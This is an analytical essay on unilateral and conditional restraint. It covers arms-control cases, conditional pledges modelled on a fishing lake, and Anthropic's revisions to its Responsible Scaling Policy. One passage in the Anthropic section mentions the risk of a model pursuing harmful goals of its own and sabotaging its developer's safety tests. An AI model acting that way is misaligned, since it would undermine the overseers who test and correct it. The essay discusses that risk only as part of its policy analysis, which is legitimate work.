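Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that rival powers could end an arms race by setting an example. In a talk to a Harvard disarmament group, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he said that "every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction." By the same logic, friendly moves might prompt friendly replies.

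Osgood set out his full plan in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces small conciliatory moves and then makes them, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes. It invites the other side to respond but does not wait for a promise before acting. If the other side reciprocates, the moves get larger. The first side keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so the plan asks far less of a government than the disarmament that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought morally required.

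Each feature addresses a different reason a rival might not respond. A public announcement makes it harder to dismiss the step as an accident or a trick. Small steps limit the loss if the rival takes advantage, and a series of them gives a suspicious government several chances to change its mind. The laboratory finding that moderate examples work about as well as drastic ones also supports this approach. But small steps involve little sacrifice, and followers respond less when the leader gives up little. A hostile government may also conclude that its pressure is working and wait for the next concession.

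President Kennedy came close to Osgood's plan in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But the three had already agreed to hold talks, so his announcement may have helped a deal that was coming anyway.

### Four cases

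Four later cases of restraint had very different results.

| Who stopped what | What rivals did | What it cost | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States gave up biological weapons (1969) | the Soviet Union signed a ban but secretly expanded its programme | little, as the US kept its nuclear weapons | yes, in 1972, without inspections |
| The United States withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons (1991) | the Soviet Union announced similar cuts eight days later | little, as most of the weapons had lost their purpose | none for these weapons |
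| The United States ended destructive anti-satellite missile tests (2022) | 36 other countries made the pledge, but not Russia, China or India | very little | none |
| Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave up anti-personnel mines (2003–2012) | Russia kept its mines and used them widely in Ukraine | little at first, much more after 2022 | already in force, but all five have left it |

**Biological weapons.** President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins three months later. The United States then destroyed its stockpile. His advisers had concluded that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. They were also relatively cheap, so if other countries took them seriously, America's weaker enemies would benefit most. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971, and governments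 signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

The Soviet Union soon set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover for a larger weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, so this success for going first was greater on paper than in practice. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better.

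Their disbelief suggests that an example can fail because the rival can't check it. Soviet officials could not see inside American laboratories, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them. We can't conclude that Nixon's decision caused the Soviet expansion, because advances in genetics were also making such weapons more attractive. The treaty still had some value, since more than 180 countries now belong to it and no government openly claims a right to have biological weapons.

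**Short-range nuclear weapons.** On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range land-based missiles, about 2,000 in total. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

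Of the four cases, this looks most like Osgood's plan. Acting without a treaty also had the advantage of speed. The two sides had needed nine years to negotiate limits on their long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union had less than three months left before it dissolved. But neither side agreed to inspections. Russia appears to have withdrawn and dismantled thousands of warheads, though nobody outside can confirm how many, and American officials have since accused it of not fulfilling some of its promises.

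The two governments also had the same reason to act. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, both feared that warheads scattered across a disintegrating state might fall into the wrong hands. The weapons Bush cut had been meant largely for a war in central Europe against the Warsaw Pact, which no longer existed. Gorbachev might have made some of his cuts without an American example, although Bush's announcement surely made it easier for him to persuade his generals.

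**Anti-satellite missiles.** In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own old satellites and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. This narrow promise still allowed it to keep such missiles, develop new ones and test them without hitting anything. The United States also had the most satellites, and so the most to lose from debris.

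By late 2023, 37 countries, including every member of the European Union, had pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Most of them had neither the missiles nor any plan to build them. The UN General Assembly supported a halt to such tests in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. Those three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed a satellite this way. Russia and China objected that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves, and they preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space. No binding treaty has followed, and any American president could withdraw the US pledge.

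Nobody carried out another destructive test between the pledge and the end of 2025. This is only weak evidence that the new norm prevented tests, because they were already rare. China, India and Russia had carried out three between them in the fifteen years before the pledge, an average of one every five years. At that rate, the chance of going nearly four years without one is almost 50% even if the pledge changed nothing.

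**Landmines.** The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Most countries have joined it, but Russia, China and the United States have not. The five states in the table joined anyway, from Lithuania in 2003 to Poland in 2012. Finland destroyed more than a million mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines across much of the front, the five governments began to reconsider their membership.

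The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa landmine treaty in March 2025, and Finland announced its own plans two weeks later. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The treaty does not allow Ukraine to withdraw during a war. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, but several other members dispute its right to do so.

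The treaty did influence some countries that stayed outside it. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to, and the legal trade had almost stopped. So one-sided restraint by a large group can make a weapon less attractive without changing the behavior of the rival that some members fear most.

### What such cases can prove

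The four cases refute sweeping claims about whether rivals follow. A rival sometimes follows, as in 1991, and sometimes signs a treaty and cheats, as after 1972. We can't estimate from these cases how often either happens, because governments choose when to restrain themselves, usually when they have little to lose by it.

This choice can make examples look more influential than they are. A weapon that has become useless to one side has often become useless to the other too, and each may give it up for its own reasons. That may explain much of what happened in 1991. A fair test would compare Gorbachev's cuts with what he would have done if Bush had said nothing, but no one can observe that.

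However, the same choice can make examples look weaker than they are. Giving up something useless proves little about a government's intentions, and followers in the 2011 experiment responded less when the leader gave up nothing by going first. Russia and China could reasonably think that the United States gave up very little with its pledge on anti-satellite tests. A larger sacrifice might have impressed them more, but states rarely offer one.

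Gorbachev was one of the rare exceptions. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear testing, to the obvious disadvantage of his weapons designers, and he repeatedly extended the halt. The United States doubted his motives, said it needed to keep testing, and carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987. The halt may have helped convince Western publics that he was serious, and the two countries signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range missiles in December 1987. But the United States did not follow his example on testing, even though the halt was a sacrifice and was easy to observe with seismometers.

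The landmine withdrawals are the best evidence of how much the risk of restraint matters, because we can compare the same states before and after that risk changed. Russia never joined the treaty, yet its neighbours kept to it for more than a decade. They left when they began to fear that they might need the mines. Russia's refusal was therefore not enough to end their restraint while the risk seemed low.

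Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the mine ban treaty. Its border is short and remote, so it probably gives up less by keeping the ban than Finland would. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, defended the decision on grounds similar to Hourdequin's, arguing that if countries like Norway abandoned the ban, the stigma against mines would weaken everywhere.

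## Limits that depend on what others do

An owner can cut back alone, fish as before, or make a conditional commitment, which is a promise of restraint that binds only if others meet a stated condition.

Suppose each tonne of fish is worth 1 to the boat that catches it, and every boat gains another 15 if the total catch stays within 60 tonnes, because the stock then survives. If all five boats take 20 tonnes, each gets 20. An owner who cuts to 12 tonnes alone gets 12, since the others still catch 80 and the stock collapses. If all five cut to 12, each gets 12 + 15 = 27. Without a pledge, cutting raises her expected gain only if the chance that all four others will cut too is above about 53%. If they decide independently, she has to be about 85% sure of each one.

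Now someone circulates a pledge to catch no more than 12 tonnes, which takes effect only if all five owners sign. Each owner gets 27 if all five sign and 20 otherwise. Signing never leaves an owner worse off than refusing, so she no longer has to guess what the others will do.

This depends on signers keeping their word. Here they have a selfish reason to do so, because a signer who took 20 tonnes would bring the total to 68 and lose the 15. But somebody still has to count the fish, because a signer who knew that the lake could really stand 70 tonnes could cheat and finish with 35.

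The pledge also changes the moral verdict. Hobbes, Hume and Johnson gave excuses for not holding back alone, but none of these justifies refusing to sign, because a signer holds back only when everybody else does. Rawls's natural duty to help set up just arrangements when the burden is moderate seems to require signing, since the signature itself involves no sacrifice. An owner who is right to refuse to cut alone may therefore still be wrong to refuse the pledge.

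When an act itself wrongs someone, promising to stop if others stop is not enough. For example, a hired killer who offers to quit once all other hired killers quit has not done his duty.

### The price of unanimity

One refusal voids the pledge. If each owner is 90% likely to sign, all five sign only 59% of the time. At least four sign 92% of the time, so the owners might require only four signatures. But if the fifth boat keeps taking 20 tonnes, each signer must cut to 10. The signers then get 25 each, and the fifth boat gets 35.

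Each owner would now prefer to stay out while the others sign. If the other four have signed, an owner gets 27 by joining them and 35 by refusing, so she can lose 8 by signing, and the 90% seems optimistic. The pledge could also work with three signers, who would each catch 6.7 tonnes and get 21.7, slightly more than the 20 they get now. The five boats together get 135 in every version that saves the lake, so the number of signatures required affects only who bears the burden of restraint and how likely the deal is.

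Real conditional limits take several forms, which differ in what somebody has to observe and who judges the result.

| Form | What somebody must observe | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | how many people have signed | the organiser |
| Minimum-participation clause | which states have ratified, and sometimes their share of the problem | the government or body that keeps the treaty's records |
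| Matching pledge | how much others have cut, in a common unit | often the party that made the pledge |
| Escape clause | what rivals are doing | usually the party that wants to leave |
| Expiry date | the calendar | nobody |

Signatures are public, but rivals often hide what they do, and this causes much of the trouble with matching pledges and escape clauses.

### Limits that start when enough sign

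An assurance contract is a set of promises that take effect only if enough people make them. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough volunteers come to the town hall. Nobody will waste effort on a dike that is too low, and that is enough to bring people who dislike free riding. Selfish townspeople will still stay at home and let the others build. But if the mayor says work won't start unless everyone in town helps, even they have a reason to come.

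But everyone might still stay at home. Someone who expects the others to stay at home gains nothing by going, so he will stay too if the walk is even slightly unpleasant. Tabarrok's remedy is to pay the signers if the contract fails. On the lake, a hotel that depends on anglers might offer each signer 1 if the pledge falls short. She would then get 21 instead of 20 if it failed and 27 instead of 20 if it succeeded, so she does better to sign whatever she expects the others to do. The hotel would risk at most 4. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

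The bonus works best when the organiser knows that everyone values the result enough to pay for it. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations vary widely and are private, and a profit-seeking organiser succeeds only half the time. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) tests an alternative in which each person chooses a threshold by saying "I will contribute if at least k people do." In the laboratory, players contributed significantly more this way than when they just chose whether to give.

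Many treaties have a similar rule, called a minimum-participation clause. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption of the harmful chemicals. Such a threshold gives bargaining power to any country needed to reach it. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

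States that don't intend to sign a treaty may still agree to a threshold, as Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) show in a model. The lake example suggests why. An owner who plans to stay outside would vote for a four-signature rule because it gives the other four a reason to sign, and so earns him 35.

Those who would have to restrain themselves may resent outsiders' gains enough to wreck the deal. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) had groups of six vote on how many members a coalition needed, then decide one by one whether to join. When every contribution was useful, the groups chose to require all six members in 72% of rounds, and coalitions usually formed. In other sessions, only the first three contributions were useful. If three people joined, each member finished with about 13.5 and each outsider with 23.5, while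 everyone finished with 10 if the coalition failed. But when groups chose to require three members, the coalition formed only about half the time.

McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. But the same six people played together for 20 rounds, so some may have refused hoping that others would take a turn. Either way, a four-boat pledge that pays 25 to signers and 35 to the outsider could fail even though every signer would gain from it.

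The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of a very strict threshold. It takes effect only if 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them still have not, although 179 states are now parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Even if each of the 44 had been 98% likely to ratify, the chance that all would do so would have been only 41%. The treaty has still been of some use. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for it to take effect, says the treaty and its monitoring network have helped create a norm against testing. The CTBTO is not a neutral judge, but North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century.

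### Matching pledges

A matching pledge commits a party to do more as others do more. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries pass laws stating how much they will cut for given cuts elsewhere. In its hypothetical example, one country offers to cut a billion tonnes of carbon for every two billion cut worldwide, up to 10 billion a year. Three others each offer 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The offers total 34 billion, which meets all four countries' conditions, so all four offers become binding without a treaty.

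If one of the three never passes its law, however, the rest can reach only 26 billion, and every offer lapses. Offers that rise gradually with what others do are less likely to collapse, but they have to be generous enough. In the experiments described earlier, most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the people they were matching. If each of the five boat owners offers to cut 0.8 tonnes for every tonne the others cut on average, the only outcome that fits all the offers is that nobody cuts anything.

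Matching also requires a common unit. Heitzig and colleagues argue that few national pledges under the Paris Agreement state a condition, and that most of those conditions are too vague to have much effect. They would write the conditions into national law, so that citizens could sue if their government did not comply. That may work where courts are independent, but in their simulations they assumed that everyone complied.

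### Escape clauses and expiry dates

With an escape clause, an actor starts restraint at once but may drop its limit if rivals do not observe a similar one. This caps the loss: an owner who cuts to 12 tonnes and takes two years to discover that the others are cheating loses 16 in total instead of 8 every year indefinitely. Cautious actors may refuse any limit without such a clause, but the limit means little if the clause is too easy to use.

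The London Naval Treaty of 1936, signed by the United States, Britain and France, had two clauses that depended on what other countries did, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* records. One limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 if Japan or Italy did not agree to the 14-inch limit by April 1937. It was easy to tell whether this condition had been met. According to Hansard (1937), the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan had declined on 27 March.

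The other clause was much harder to apply. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship that broke the treaty's limits, each member could depart from them as far as it thought its own security required. The member first had to give notice and reasons, consult the others and wait three months. By early 1938 the members suspected that Japan was building battleships above the 35,000-ton limit, but Japan would not say whether it was. France told the others that it could not establish this with certainty, according to a telegram from Herschel Johnson, an American diplomat in London. The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a forbidden ship, but thought that Japan's secrecy affected American security. Papers Past's *Naval Force* reports that the United States gave formal notice at the start of April, while France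 held back.

The suspicion was correct. Japan had started work in November 1937 on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. A clause that required proof would have held the Americans to the limit while Japan exceeded it. But a clause that lets each party act on suspicion will sometimes release a party from the limit by mistake. If the boat owners' fish counts wrongly suggest cheating one year in twenty, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 40%. Consultation and a waiting period give the parties time to discover the error before the deal collapses.

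Some AI developers have written similar terms into their safety policies, and nuclear powers now apply them to weapons testing. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reports that President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, and that President Putin promised to respond to any American test. If each government tests only in response to the other, neither will test. But Trump has accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny, and each government decides for itself whether a rival has tested.

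An expiry date avoids arguments about evidence and makes it easier to accept a limit that might later become dangerous, but the limit lapses even if everyone has kept to it. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied, and that Russia said it would keep to the limits anyway for as long as the Americans did. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia and its allies were still expressing regret that the proposal had come to nothing.

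Russia's promise therefore has an escape clause, and Russia decides when it applies. Isachenkov (2026) notes in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* that inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Satellite images can show how many missile silos there are, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

### Conditions chosen to fail

A condition can be an excuse. An owner who doesn't want to cut back can seem willing by offering to do so if every boat on the next lake does too. She knows they won't, so she gives up nothing by offering.

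*Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) proposes that other people's unwillingness to do their part in a joint duty excuses me from mine only if I would have done it had they been willing. By this test, two owners are both at fault if each says "I would cut if he would" but neither would.

Nobody can observe what an actor would have done, but there is often some evidence. Sincere actors tend to choose conditions that others could accept, state them precisely and try to get others to meet them. Signing a binding pledge is stronger evidence, because an owner who signs only for show will have to cut if the rest sign too.

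The nuclear talks are harder to judge. The United States wants a new agreement to deal with China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join at this stage and says the United States and Russia have a special responsibility to cut first. Both positions are partly reasonable, since China's arsenal is growing quickly but is still by far the smallest of the three. But each government could keep citing the other's refusal for decades. The United States could show its sincerity by accepting Russia's interim limits while pressing China to join, although it would then be relying on a rival it can't inspect.

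### Who goes first

If everyone waits for everyone else to act, no one starts. This objection is serious against a vague readiness to follow, but weaker against a written pledge, because five owners can all sign on the same evening before any of them has cut. If every tonne above 60 harms the lake, though, the harm continues while they wait for the last signature.

A small unconditional step, combined with a larger conditional offer, can break the deadlock. When each owner offered only to cut 0.8 tonnes for every tonne the others cut, no one cut anything. If each also cuts 1.6 tonnes unconditionally, all the offers are met when each owner cuts 8 tonnes in total, because 1.6 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.

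Suppose only one owner is prepared to start. She cuts 2 tonnes immediately and offers to come down to 12 if all five sign. She gets 27 if the pledge succeeds, but only 18 if it fails. If the pledge had a 30% chance without her step, the step is worth it to her only if it raises the chance to about 46%. For the five owners together, a rise to 34% is enough, even if nobody catches the 2 tonnes she left. If her step raises the chance to somewhere between those two figures, she can expect to lose by going first while the group as a whole gains, and whether she ought to do it depends on how much she owes the others.

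Whoever moves first has a reason to keep the first step small. Heitzig and colleagues warn that countries which already act unconditionally have less left to offer, as also happens in Hoel's model. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020, and offered 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The EU itself decided what counted as comparable, and it never adopted the higher target. By 2020 its emissions had fallen by a little over 30% anyway, partly because of the pandemic, so it had probably been bargaining with cuts it could have made without a deal.

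## AI developers' safety promises and how they became conditional

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has a safety policy with the same two parts as the EU's climate offer of 2007. The company will observe modest limits whatever its rivals do, and stricter ones depending on what they do. Its original position, in 2023, was more like that of a boat owner who announces that she will stop fishing if the stock looks thin, whatever the other boats do, except in an extreme emergency.

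### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Scaling means training models with more data and computing power, which tends to make them more capable. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes an Anthropic researcher who cited the company's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready.

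The policy always had an escape clause, which became broader over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Version 2, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

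The policy changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of its main rivals, adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's announcement. By early 2026 eleven other companies had such a framework, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had drawn on these frameworks.

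Rivals followed Anthropic's example by publishing safety policies of their own, which required little sacrifice. Anthropic never had to pause under its policy, so nobody found out whether rivals would have paused too.

### A collective action problem

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It blamed a collective action problem, arguing that the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reports.

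If rivals carry on as before, a pause by Anthropic alone is at worst futile. It becomes self-defeating only if Anthropic's absence makes the rivals more dangerous or brings in a worse developer. If four rivals each build a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 34%. A fifth system from Anthropic with the same risk would raise that to 41%. To bring it back to 34%, Anthropic's presence would have to cut each rival's risk to about 7.6%, or to about 8.8% if Anthropic's own system were half as risky as theirs. Anthropic may have that much influence, through its example and through research that others can use, but the policy contains no estimate of it.

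The result is different when one developer's model can substitute for another's. Suppose a hostile government wants to steal the weights of a powerful model, the numbers needed to run a copy. If four companies have equally good models and the government has a 50% chance of success at each, it will get at least one model 94% of the time. If Anthropic makes theft from its own servers impossible, that figure falls only to 88%. If Anthropic had the only such model, the same work would have cut the government's chances from 50% to zero. A condition about rivals makes much more sense for this danger than for the first.

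Version 3.0 partly reflects that difference by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Protection against theft by powerful states now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic notes that RAND, an American research institute, considers the highest level of such security currently impossible.

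Anthropic treated another duty the same way. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to this, although it recommends something similar to the industry and may cover some of it in its reports. The same reason applies less well here, because a model that sabotages its developer's safety tests is dangerous however badly other companies behave.

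Anthropic took on some new duties in exchange. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals on which it will grade itself. It may still go ahead with a dangerous model by arguing that its rivals' models are dangerous too. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to seek regulation.

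### The three scenarios of Appendix A

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which then meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A six-month lead can therefore require at most about six months of delay, and Anthropic never has to fall behind. Restraint is least wasteful in this case because during those months no rival can offer a substitute for what Anthropic holds back.

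The second situation is when competitors have strong safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it does. This makes Anthropic a conditional cooperator, but the condition is hard to meet because it fails if even one company is careless or secretive. If there are four such competitors, and each has an independent 70% chance of being able to prove that its safeguards are strong, the chance that all four can is only 24%.

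Anthropic calls the third commitment "general upleveling". If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. This commitment is weaker than the other two, but it applies if even one competitor has such a safeguard, whereas the second applies only if all competitors have good safeguards.

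Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, but now it starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals are strict or far behind. The table shows what this means for a highly capable model.

| What Anthropic can establish | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | strict safeguards or a pause | a strong safety argument, or delay while the lead lasts |
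| Every close rival has strong safeguards | strict safeguards or a pause | match the rivals, or delay |
| A close rival is careless | may lower its safeguards | no duty to delay |
| It can't tell | strict safeguards or a pause | no duty to delay |

The bottom row probably matters most, because companies know little about the models their rivals use internally, just as the signers of the 1936 London Naval Treaty knew little about Japan's shipyards. Under that treaty and under version 2, a party that couldn't establish what its rivals were doing had at least some reason to keep to the limit. Under version 3, Anthropic isn't bound by the limit in that situation.

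Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the wording of the three situations but changes the definition of "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress when it would otherwise have halved, progress would continue at its old rate and the second test would not be met. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect a runaway acceleration. Even so, the first two commitments may take effect later than under a broader definition.

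Since April, Anthropic has also said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) calls this a clarification, because it was always free to pause. That is true, but others can't rely on Anthropic to pause just because it is free to.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023 he had helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and he joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. He says he wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to adopt and build agreement about the risks. He says he never wanted them to make careful companies stop while others carried on.

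Karnofsky argues that the promise to pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have forced the company to stop work for years, at enormous cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public, so staff were under great pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions. But two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic had announced that its newest model was below a threshold for automated research, while admitting that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had crossed it, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like.

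This is a good argument against letting a company decide when its own promise applies. It's less clearly an argument against the promise itself, because an outside body could have made that decision. The pressure also remains, because a finding that a model is highly capable still activates the commitments in the appendix and can lead to an outside review.

His second argument concerns what he calls the grey zone, where a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices make biological weapons. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they would. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before the studies finish. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused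 in the grey zone would seem to be crying wolf.

Karnofsky may well be right about how others would react, but a pause could be prudent even if it persuaded nobody. On Parfit's view of small chances, an uncertain risk of a very large disaster can be a strong reason to hold back, even when others find the evidence unconvincing. If the grey zone is as wide as Karnofsky believes, a company that waits for compelling proof may act too late.

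Karnofsky's third argument is that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, and would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He adds that the present situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains when the other holds back, but both would rather hold back together than compete. Karnofsky presumably doubts that every rival has this preference. If a rival would rather race even when it could have a joint pause, no example or conditional offer will persuade it to pause, and only a law could make it do so.

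This goes further than the policy he drafted. In a collective action problem, the parties would gain by acting together, and Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If the policy is right, Anthropic should be looking for agreements with its competitors, but if Karnofsky is right, time spent on such agreements is mostly wasted unless the competitors' preferences change.

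He thinks a lone pause could be the right choice in some future circumstances, whether or not one judges acts by their consequences, and has written privately about what those circumstances might be. But he rejects committing to one in advance, because whether to pause would depend on the politics of the time and the evidence the company could show. He also suggests that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, which is a reason to stay in front, though every company that wants to win has the same reason.

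### People who relied on the promise

Critics of the change mostly accept that the old policy would not have worked, but they complain that Anthropic let people believe it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

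thezvi also recounts an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had cited the pause wording, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is a fair reading of some of his words, but a person who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know what it will do.

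Habryka says the promise benefited Anthropic by reassuring people who might have objected to working there, or to others working there. Other critics say that people chose careers partly because of it. Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in this, but is surprised by how few specific examples people have given of who promised what to whom. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

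A second complaint is that a commitment the company can revise whenever it likes is no commitment. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy. Karnofsky replies that he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. A promise that is difficult to withdraw does give more assurance than one that is easy to withdraw. But all of the difficulty was inside Anthropic. Its board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and nobody who had relied on the promise had a vote.

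Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while reporting a high risk and releasing the model anyway will not. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they became more positive after studying it.

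They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would be harmful. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could publish more about the risks and admit that it would not pause alone. They prefer the third option. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

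Their preference is reasonable if those were the only options, but the temptation in the second option remains. Anthropic can still justify a risky release by comparing itself with its rivals, and Williams and Freund concede that it largely judges its own compliance. Having its board and Trust approve such arguments should help. Williams and Freund suggest it could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

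### Can rivals release a company from a promise to the public?

Suppose the boat owner promised the villagers around the lake that she would stop at 12 tonnes, and the other four boats still catch 20. If she had only been following a sensible rule, Hobbes and Hume would give her an excuse to stop following it. But she made a promise, and the villagers haven't released her from it. When two rivals promise each other restraint, a breach by one normally frees the other from that promise, but not from promises to anyone else. Similarly, on Karnein's view, the owner can't excuse herself to those who depend on the lake by pointing to other people's shirking.

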